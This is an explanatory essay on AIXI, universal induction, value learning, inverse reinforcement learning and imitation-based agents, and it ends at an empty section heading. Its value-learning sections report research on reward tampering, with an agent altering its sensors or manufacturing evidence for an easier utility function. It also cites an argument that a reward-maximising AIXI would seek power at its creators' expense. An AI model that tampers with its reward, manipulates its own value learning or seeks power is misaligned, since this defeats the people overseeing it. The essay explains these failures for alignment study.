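# Learning human preferences without a reward function: AIXI, universal imitation and embedded agents

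## Universal induction, AIXI and the place of reward

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI combines a method for predicting any computable sequence with a rule for choosing actions. The agent pursues only a numerical reward, which it receives along with its observations.

The definition does not tie that reward to what people want. The usual plan for closing this gap, value learning, is to infer what people value from their behaviour or feedback and then have the agent maximise it. A rival proposal skips inferring values and uses the same inductive method to learn a policy, a rule for how to act, directly from examples of right behaviour. Both plans build on parts of AIXI and share its theory of prediction.

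### Predicting with every program at once

Ray Solomonoff published the theory of universal induction in 1964. It deals with predicting the next symbol in a sequence from the ones before it, as in the number series of an IQ test.

Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs for a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. A program fits the data if its output begins with the data seen so far, and what it prints next is its prediction. Many programs fit any finite stretch of data but predict different next symbols, so they need weights. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain as the chance of writing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more, in line with Occam's razor, but no explanation that fits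 the data ever gets zero weight.

Suppose only two programs fit the first twenty symbols. One is 10 bits long and prints 0 next, and the other is 13 bits long and prints 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If a 1 then arrives, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one takes all the weight. Hypotheses may also assign probabilities to symbols instead of predicting a definite one. Bayes' rule then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the symbol that arrived, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

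Write ν for a hypothesis, w(ν) for its starting weight and ν(x) for the probability it gives to a string x. The weighted average over all of them is the universal mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), with w(ν) = 2^−K(ν)

Here K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. The sum covers every hypothesis whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, which includes all computable hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter note that this sum and the coin-flip version differ by at most a constant factor.

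### Why the total error is finite

Let μ be the process that really generates the data. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x), for every string x

This property is called dominance. Although w(μ) may be tiny, it is the same for strings of every length, and that is enough to bound the error.

If a sequence is deterministic, the true hypothesis μ gives it probability 1, so the mixture gives it at least 2^−K(μ), however long it runs. That probability is the product of all the one-step predictions. Define the surprise at each step as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the symbol that came. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the total surprise never exceeds K(μ) bits. Each time the predictor gives the right symbol a probability of one half or less, the total grows by at least one bit, so if the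 true program is 100 bits long, this can happen at most 100 times. Rathmanner and Hutter bound the probability given to wrong symbols, summed over all time, by K(μ) · ln 2, or about 69 for a 100-bit program.

Even a perfect predictor makes mistakes on random data, so the useful measure is the distance between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. Solomonoff gave a bound on this distance 14 years after the original theory, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. For binary sequences, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) bounds the sum of the expected squared differences over all steps by ½ · ln 2 · K(μ), plus a constant. The proof again splits a global quantity into one term per step. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) carries it out with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is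 from another. It follows that in a long enough sequence the predictions are within any chosen distance of the true probabilities at all but a chosen fraction of positions.

These bounds depend on program length, which depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer adds only a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) concede in *From AGI to ASI* that this may matter in practice. The bounds also limit the total error without determining when errors occur. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, after a run of n ones, the mixture assigns a 0 a probability of roughly 2^−K(n), which is higher when n has a short description. It therefore gives a 0 a slightly higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Both probabilities are negligible, but a predictor can be right for a very long time without using up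 the total error the bound allows.

### From predictor to agent

Unlike a predictor, which only observes, Hutter's agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. The sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… is called the history. A policy gives the probability of each action after any history, and an environment gives the probability of each percept after any history and action.

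Hypotheses about sequences now become hypotheses about environments: programs that read the actions and print the percepts. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the mixture as

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The double bar marks the actions as inputs. An environment gains weight when it predicts the percepts well, given the actions taken. AIXI treats its own action as an intervention, something it sets freely, so its choice of action does not count as evidence about which environment is the true one.

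To act, AIXI plans. In cycle k, with m the last cycle it cares about, it picks the action aₖ that attains the maximum in

max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ…eₘ | history, aₖ…aₘ)

AIXI chooses an action by working backwards from the last cycle, m. It first adds up the rewards in each possible future up to that cycle. For the last cycle, it averages these totals over the percepts that might follow each action and keeps the action with the highest average. It then does the same for the cycle before, assuming that the best action will follow, and so on back to the present. The maximum and the average have to alternate in this order because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the earlier percepts, so the plan accounts for what the agent will have learned by then. Kim and Lee define AIXI more briefly as the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ. The name combines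 "AI" with the Greek letter xi.

A small case shows what planning adds. Suppose that only two environments carry any weight and that the agent has two actions, L and R, with these rewards:

| Action | Environment A (weight 0.8) | Environment B (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With one step to go, L has an expected reward of 0.2 and R has 0.3, so R is better. With two steps, starting with R earns 0.3 and leaves the weights unchanged, because R gives the same reward in both environments. R is again the better choice at the second step, for a total of 0.60. Starting with L reveals which environment the agent is in. With probability 0.8 the reward is 0, so the environment must be A, and the agent switches to R for a total of 0.3. With probability 0.2 the reward is 1, so the environment must be B, and the agent stays with L for a total of 2. The expected total is 0.8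 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.64, so L is the better first action.

The agent needs no separate bonus for curiosity to explore here, and it explores only when it expects the reward gained to outweigh the reward given up. Over two steps, L is the better first action if B has a weight above about 18 per cent. Over ten steps, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent. Below the threshold, the agent never tries L. Genewein and colleagues describe the same behaviour in general terms, saying that AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is sufficiently certain.

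In environment B, an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses R forever and gives up 0.7 at every step, even though its predictions are flawless, since it expects 0.3 and receives 0.3. Hutter describes a similar failure in an agent that has to find the lowest value of an unknown function with two possible inputs, where every assignment of the values 1 to 4 is equally likely. The agent tries one input, gets a 2, calculates that the other has an expected value of 2.5, and repeats the first indefinitely. Convergence of the mixture guarantees good predictions only for the course of action the agent takes.

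For this reason, the guarantees for AIXI are weaker than those for Solomonoff's predictor. For prediction, Hutter gives a bound on the average excess loss relative to a predictor that knows μ, and this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n over n predictions. He adds that no active agent can have a similar bound. For example, if the first action is an irreversible choice between two doors, and the reward is behind the left door in one environment and the right door in another, every deterministic policy fails in one of the two. Genewein and colleagues therefore state AIXI's optimality as an average, saying that no agent achieves a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. For individual environments, Kim and Lee cite a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter on deterministic policies, including AIXI. When values range from 0 to 1, no such policy can guarantee,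 in every environment, that its shortfall from the best achievable value will eventually stay below one quarter.

### Where human preferences could enter

Hutter's formalism first treats the agent and the environment symmetrically, as two machines that each read what the other writes. Hutter breaks this symmetry by adding a reward because, he says, humans will eventually be the environment and want to "dictate what is good and what is wrong".

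AIXI chooses actions to maximise the expected value of rₖ + … + rₘ. The rest of the percept, including whatever people say, write or demonstrate, affects that choice only through ξ, as evidence about which environment is the real one. An AIXI that had watched people for years might predict their choices very well, but it would act on that knowledge only where doing so raised the expected reward. If every environment gave a constant reward, all actions would have the same expected reward.

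In Hutter's account of learning from examples, a teacher shows the agent pairs, such as an object and its name or a chess position and a sensible move. Sometimes the teacher leaves the second item blank and rewards the agent for filling it in correctly. The examples arrive as observations, and the mixture learns the relation behind them without any reward, because the short programs that reproduce the examples must contain that relation in some form. The agent needs reward only to learn that it should fill in the blanks, which takes a small, fixed number of bits. Without examples, it would have to learn the whole relation from reward, which is far slower. Hutter offers this as a motivating argument and does not prove it, but it seems to identify the difficulty well. The agent can learn what humans prefer without reward, but its motive for acting on those preferences still has to come from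 reward.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an earlier argument that AIXI's pursuit of reward would lead it to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it. The paper extends AIXI to utility functions that score histories directly, without a reward signal. The resulting agent still plans, and someone still has to supply its utility function.

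### Incomputability and the grain of truth

No computer can run AIXI. The mixture alone is an infinite sum, which a computer can approximate from below, but with no way to determine the remaining error. Picking the best action is harder, since two actions may have exactly equal values and no finite approximation can confirm a tie. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) called AIXI limit-computable, meaning that some program's successive guesses converge on the right answer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, but that a version that accepts actions within a small margin ε of the best is. Hutter also defined a computable relative, AIXItl, which competes only with agents of limited program length l and computation time t. Its running time grows as t · 2^l, so it is also only of theoretical interest.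 Working systems are more loosely related to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large sequence predictor on internet-scale data can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, and that planning could be added on top.

AIXI's incomputability also affects what it can learn. Every result above assumes that the mixture gives some positive weight to the process that generates the history. This condition is called the grain of truth, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) credits it to the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer. Where it holds, dominance follows, and a classic theorem then guarantees that the agent's predictions about its entire future, under the policy it follows, converge to the truth with probability one. AIXI meets the condition in any computable environment, but not in a world that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI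 is incomputable and its hypotheses are all computable. Adding the missing hypothesis by hand does not help, because a larger class changes the mixture. That may change the best policy, and the new policy may lie outside the other agent's class. The class has to contain, from the start, the policies that agents reasoning over it would adopt. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) poses this as a problem about players who must hold beliefs about one another's strategies. Known solutions use reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

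### Three separate choices

AIXI's definition fixes three choices that a designer could make separately: whether the agent receives a reward, whether it plans, and whether it treats itself as part of the world.

Solomonoff's predictor has no reward and does no planning, so induction requires neither. An agent can also use a reward without planning, as Kim and Lee show with AIQI, a universal agent that simulates no futures. AIQI applies induction to the returns that followed its past actions and predicts the return from each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally chooses at random. Kim and Lee prove that, given a suitable grain of truth, AIQI comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run.

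AIXI plans to maximize the reward it receives from an environment that it is not part of. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. Such an agent is dualistic, meaning that it interacts with its environment only through fixed inputs and outputs, and nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. An embedded agent is part of the world it models, and that world can change it.

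## The two-step view: learn what people value, then plan for it

Value learning keeps AIXI's planning but has the agent plan for a goal inferred from what people do or say.

The argument for this approach is that an agent can do more with a goal than with a record of behaviour. If a program watches an average chess player and learns only to predict the player's moves, it will play average chess. If it works out that the player is trying to give checkmate, it can find mates the player would have missed, in positions it has never seen. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists the usual reasons for learning a reward instead of a policy: the agent may have to outperform people, work in new environments or have a goal that people can inspect. A reward function is also usually much shorter to state than the behaviour it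 produces. And an agent can make use of its uncertainty about a goal by keeping several candidates open and asking a question when the answer would change what it does.

The best-known method for the first step is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour, usually on the assumption that the person acts optimally or nearly so. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it.

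### An agent with many possible utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a value learner for agents of AIXI's kind. Its goals take the form of utility functions, each of which assigns a number to a whole history. The agent has a probability distribution over many such functions, and it chooses the action a that maximises

Σ(h) P(h | history, a) · Σ(U) P(U | h) · U(h)

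Here h runs over the complete histories that could follow, and P(h | history, a) is the probability of each if the agent takes a now and keeps choosing in the same way. The inner sum averages the utility functions, weighted by their probability given h. The agent therefore scores each possible future by what it would believe about values after living through it, rather than by what it believes now.

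The post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the design with a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.6 to "work" and 0.4 to "home", and a delivery to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to the workplace has an expected utility of 0.6. If the drone can ask first, and the delay reduces utility by 0.1, the expected utility is 0.9, because the drone will learn which utility function applies before it delivers. An agent that settled on the more likely function at the start would assign no value to asking.

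The formula needs a value for P(U | h), which AIXI's universal mixture does not provide. Hypotheses in the mixture gain weight by predicting percepts, but a utility function only ranks histories. Before evidence can be used to judge utility functions, a designer has to supply a set of candidates, a starting probability for each, and a rule for how likely each observation would be if a given candidate were the right one. *Superintelligence 21*, a post from a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the choice of starting probabilities as an open research question. The rule looks even harder to specify. For the drone, it is that owners who say "home" want the sandwich at home, but for human values in general it would have to be a theory of how values affect behaviour.

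### Reward as evidence

A plain reward signal spares the designer this work, since people only have to give reward when they are satisfied. But the agent then tries to maximize the signal itself. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program tries to win. A more capable one may find that it can alter its sensors to report 1 permanently, which is easier and yields at least as much reward. Researchers call this reward tampering or wireheading. Value learning can avoid this because the agent treats the signal as evidence of what people value. In an example from *Superintelligence 21*, an agent rewarded for hearing the word "friendly" tries to get people to say it as often as possible, whereas a value learner treats the word as information and may do things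 that it does not expect anyone to call friendly.

Everitt and Hutter's design, value reinforcement learning, assumes that a person with a hidden utility function u looks at the state of the world s and sends the reward u(s). The agent sees a reward r, which may differ if something has interfered with the sensor. It uses r to update its probabilities C(u) for the candidate functions, and it values an action by

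V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

where the sum runs over s, r and u, and B holds the agent's predictions of states and of the rewards it will see.

On its own, this leaves the formula equivalent to maximising expected reward. Once the agent has seen reward r in state s, only functions with u(s) = r remain, so the average of u(s) over them is r.

The paper shows the effect with two candidate functions. Both give a neutral chess position 0, but u₁ gives losing −1 and u₂ gives losing +1. The agent thinks u₁ is twice as likely, and u₁ is correct. If the agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor always read 1, it is certain to see a reward that only u₂ can explain, so it expects to end up convinced that losing was good. It therefore values losing with a broken sensor at 1 and the neutral position at 0, and chooses to create evidence for u₂, which is easier to satisfy, rather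 than pursue the more likely u₁.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem that an agent learning values already has some, and these can give it a motive to manipulate what it learns. Drawing on this work, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take only actions after which its prediction of the reward it will see, B(r | s), equals the prediction implied by its beliefs about utility, C(r | s). A sensor stuck at 1 fails this test after a loss, because B assigns a reward of 1 a probability of 1 and C assigns it only 1/3. Under any permitted action, the agent's expected beliefs about utility after the reward equal its beliefs before it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where seeing milk should change one's beliefs about the milk, but deciding to look should not. The value of an action then reduces to Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), which no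 longer contains the reward. Losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

In a toy simulation, agents could choose among 20 states, some with sensors that inverted the reward or got stuck at its lowest or highest value. The reward maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constraint left the other agent only states with working sensors. This confirms the algebra, but it is weak evidence about harder cases, since the agent worked out C(u) from two states that the designers knew to be sound and had given it. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions and the choice of C(u) open. The constraint also permits some tampering, because a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies it in any state where the agent was sure of receiving 0 anyway.

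### Sharing a reward that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a robot should not simply infer a person's reward and adopt it as its own. A robot that watches people drink coffee in the morning should want them to have coffee, rather than want coffee itself. In their proposal, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which depends on the state s, their actions a^H and a^R, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over it and learns from what the human does.

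Because the human and the robot share the payoff, the human has a reason to teach. In the paper's example, paperclips are worth θ each and staples 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination, then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. At θ = 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9, instead of 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the human does this whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, and this assumption can fail because people know that a machine is learning from them.

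Solving such games takes a great deal of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a Minecraft assistant that helps with a building it has not seen, out of more than 10^400 possibilities. It reduced the number of building actions a simulated player took from about 200 to 158. They argue that assistance games also remove a motive for deception, since the assistant's reward depends on the true goal and not on the user's approval. But assistance games, like Dewey's formula, don't supply the model they need of how people act given what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the assistant may do badly with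 real people if that model is wrong.

### Why behaviour does not fix a reward

Even an observer who knows exactly how rational a person is cannot pin down that person's reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both set out the reason. Take any function h of the state and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + β · Σ(s′) h(s′) · p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

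where p gives the chances of the next state s′ and β discounts the future. The person in effect receives h on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole path the payments cancel, apart from a fixed amount at the start, so behaviour stays the same. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S| · |A| rewards to find, but a policy has only |S| · (|A| − 1) free values, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. Economists who study the problem add |S| restrictions, for instance by setting the reward of one action in each state to zero.

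This ambiguity matters most in new environments, where the two-step view is supposed to be most useful. The payments cancel only under the original p, so two rewards that explained all past behaviour equally well can recommend different actions when actions have other consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments would resolve this ambiguity. Their result concerns a deeper one, which no amount of watching resolves because the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

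They describe a person by a pair: a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Three pairs always fit it, as with someone who takes the stairs every morning and never the lift:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for the stairs, 0 for the lift | Likes the stairs |
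| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for the stairs, 0 for the lift | Dislikes the stairs and always chooses wrongly |
| Fixed: takes the stairs whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and follows a routine |

The same construction works for any policy. If the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else, the rational planner reproduces the policy. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives the same policy. An assistant that could brick up the staircase would get three different answers about whether to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so more data cannot help.

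A cautious agent cannot solve this problem by hedging either. Let R be the reward with the largest gap D between the best and worst totals that any policy can achieve. A policy that falls short of the best total by x under R falls short by D − x under −R. One of these shortfalls is at least D/2, so every policy risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

Inductive agents like AIXI naturally prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the measure used in the universal mixture. A few instructions can compute the policy from the shortest pair that fits the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more can turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant c bits longer than the shortest pair. Likewise, a few instructions turn the true pair (p, R) into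 (−p, −R), which fits the behaviour equally well but reverses every value. If c is 3 bits, the weights of R and −R differ by a factor of at most 8, and either may be the larger.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to include the exact size of every human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If this made the true pair 100 bits longer, it would have 2^−100 times the weight of a degenerate pair. This part is a conjecture, and one can doubt it because the shortest description of human behaviour may well describe it in terms of human values, in which case the true pair would be about as short as any. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that different cultures, and even one person on different occasions, divide the same behaviour differently into aims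 and mistakes, so any one division must contain information that the behaviour lacks. That reply seems plausible but not decisive. The argument about R and −R does not depend on the true pair being longer.

It depends on the programming language being reasonable. In a contrived language, the symbol 0 could stand for the true pair, but choosing that language would require already knowing the pair.

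This is consistent with the convergence theorems for universal induction. A mixture over planner–reward pairs would come to predict the person's behaviour very well. But all the pairs that yield the same policy make the same predictions, so evidence never changes their relative weights. Induction can therefore identify the policy without identifying the reward, though *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function* argues that utility functions can be derived from an induced policy.

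### What has to be added

People infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions because observation alone cannot establish them. On this reading, their theorem leaves value learning possible but shows that someone has to supply an input beyond observation. The replies to the theorem differ in what that input is.

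Most work assumes that people are roughly rational. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, so people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This rules out the anti-rational and fixed planners. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning, and shows that what an observer can infer depends heavily on the rationality assumption. If the observer assumes only that the demonstrator's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, it can find the preferred action in each state but not how the other actions rank. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can bound the error in the whole inferred reward. According to the paper, however, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of the value of every action. Real people also err systematically, and an observer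 who expects only random errors will mistake a habitual error for a preference.

A natural next step is to model the biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) surveys attempts to estimate how rational people are, or to learn their decision procedures from data. Bias can even make preferences easier to learn. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so their choice reveals nothing about those rewards. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer learns more from the second person, but only if it knows about the optimism.

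Another option is to ask people directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, fits a reward to people's choices between pairs of outputs. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of each choice as η + β · Δ, where Δ is the difference in value on reflection, β is how much attention the person pays and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. If the defaults are free to vary, any set of rewards fits any set of choices, which is a milder form of the fixed planner problem. With the defaults set to zero, the standard method can still rank options wrongly. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and most people choose correctly in every pair, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the others. The fitted reward can then rank B above A. In votes from Chatbot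 Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, Xing found more cyclic patterns than sampling noise would explain, and no single scale of reward can represent them. He suggests using response times and eye movements as further evidence.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) considered what an observer could learn by interfering. Their user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, and the observer sees only the choices. A user who overlooks half of all successes, and whose options succeed at rates of 0.8 and 0.4, behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed at rates of 0.4 and 0.2, so watching cannot tell them apart. The observer can test for confirmation bias by making a favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user abandons it, while a user who discounts unwelcome results stays. If the user was confident enough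 beforehand, a finite number of failures is enough to tell the two apart with any desired reliability. The test cannot detect a user who overlooks successes, because that user and an unbiased one both see a forced failure as a failure. It also requires the system to withhold good outcomes from the people it is meant to help, and it can only distinguish between two models of the user that the observer already has.

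### Utility functions for AIXI, and the limits of reward

Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* works out what AIXI needs to pursue a utility function once someone has settled on one. One condition is continuity, which means that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility to any desired accuracy. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.

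A less expected difficulty is that the universal mixture includes programs that stop printing after finitely many symbols, and no algorithm can remove them all. A common interpretation treats stopping as the agent's death, but it could equally mean that the hypothesis makes no further predictions. Under the second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter pessimistically assume the worst continuation that the rewards allow.

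Whether endings are interpreted as death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or end the interaction. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If endings are deaths, always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. If they reflect ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still gives 1 per step because that is the smallest reward available, so always taking action 2 has a value of 4/3. When the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, both interpretations give the same values. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the endings correspond to death, but they do not think that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism either.

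The agents' utility functions score histories of actions and percepts, not the state of the world. An agent can therefore score well by tampering with its percepts, unless the function also penalises the actions it used to do so.

Researchers dispute whether utility functions can express more than rewards. The reward hypothesis, associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, report a 2023 proof by Bowling and colleagues that a reward depending only on the current situation can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and the fifth concerns timing. Abel and colleagues doubt that all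 goals satisfy these axioms, which require a definite ranking of every pair of outcomes, including any trade-off between happiness and justice. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, goes further and argues from impossibility theorems in ethics that an advanced AI should not have a utility function.

One can defend the hypothesis by letting the utility function depend on the whole history. Dewey pointed out that any agent then counts as a utility maximiser, because we can assign 1 to histories in which every action is the one the agent would have taken, and 0 to the rest. This utility function is copied from the agent's behaviour, like the reward for the rational planner in the table, so it gives no guidance about anything the agent has not already decided.

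A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais challenges the axioms. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If u is the utility of each prize and nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies 0.11 · u(1) > 0.10 · u(5) and the second implies the reverse, so no utilities fit both. Either these people value certainty in a way that the axioms exclude, or they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A value learner would have to choose between these two explanations, but people's choices are consistent with both.

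## The one-step view: learn the policy itself from examples

If watching people shows what they do but not which reward explains it, an agent can leave out the reward and act on the policy it has learned. Akira Pyinya proposed a model of this kind in a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, starting with *Beyond Rewards and Values*. Pyinya named it Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI) because it resembles common law, in which courts decide new cases by following earlier ones. An ACI agent uses Solomonoff induction to learn how to behave from examples of right behaviour.

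In the comments on the post, Pyinya argues that the two steps of value learning interfere with each other. An agent that does not yet know what matters cannot tell which information is worth gathering, but it needs a lot of information to find out what matters. A bacterium following a trail of nutrients avoids this problem because natural selection has already given it a policy. On this view, an agent should gather information only when doing so is part of its policy.

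### Two barriers in AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor works on a single sequence and does not assume a boundary between an agent and its world. Pyinya therefore looked for the points where AIXI adds such assumptions, and *Beyond Rewards and Values* identifies two, which it calls barriers. The first is the dualistic separation of the agent from its environment. The second is the separation of reward from observation inside each percept, which assumes that the agent can always tell them apart. The second barrier depends on the first, because an agent's input must be well defined before it can be divided into reward and observation.

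ACI removes only the second barrier. Its percepts are plain observations, with no part singled out to guide the agent's actions. ACI agents are still immortal and unchangeable, like AIXI, and Pyinya left a version without the first barrier for later work. The model is therefore only partly non-dualistic, although the post's subtitle uses that term for the approach.

### Weighing policies instead of environments

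An agent with no reward to maximise needs another way to choose actions. Pyinya points out that imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrated behaviour, resembles Solomonoff induction because both predict the next item in a sequence. Case-based reasoning, which handles a new problem by finding similar old ones and acting as before, also predicts the next item. ACI is meant to relate to these methods as AIXI relates to reward-seeking agents.

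Definition 1 in the post describes an agent that acts in cycles. A memory stores every past percept and action. In each cycle, a component called the policy evaluator uses Solomonoff induction to give a probability to every hypothetical policy, and the agent takes an action drawn from those policies according to their probabilities. With π for a policy and a starting weight w(π) = 2^−K(π), this amounts to

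w(π | history) ∝ w(π) · π(a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · … · π(aₖ | a₁e₁…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁)

P(next action = a | history) = Σ w(π | history) · π(a | history)

A policy gains weight here by predicting actions, much as an environment in AIXI gains weight by predicting percepts. Definition 1 is less clear than these formulas because it ties a policy's probability to the length of a program that outputs both actions and percepts, and such a program would have to predict both the demonstrator and the world. The formulas follow a later post, *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function*, in which policies assign probabilities only to actions.

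Unlike AIXI, which always takes the action it rates highest, an ACI agent picks actions at random, each with the probability it assigns to the demonstrator taking it. This lets it imitate a demonstrator whose behavior varies. If a demonstrator takes the bus on seven days in ten and walks on the other three, an agent that always chose the likelier action would never walk. But ACI doesn't distinguish variation in the demonstrator's behavior from the agent's own uncertainty. The agent could also assign the bus a probability of 0.7 because it is unsure whether the demonstrator always takes the bus or always walks. If the demonstrator always takes the bus, the agent will then wrongly walk on three days in ten.

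The candidate policies include programs that print the same action forever, programs that follow fixed reflexes, and programs that plan towards a goal. They exclude AIXI, which no program can compute, but include its bounded version, AIXItl. Pyinya expects useful policies to combine many sub-policies, as when an animal's reflexes switch off its appetite once it has eaten enough. One sketch of such a policy checks first whether an action is lawful, then whether it endangers the agent, and then whether the food it would bring is worth the energy it would use. None of these parts is an ultimate goal that the others serve.

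### Which actions count as examples

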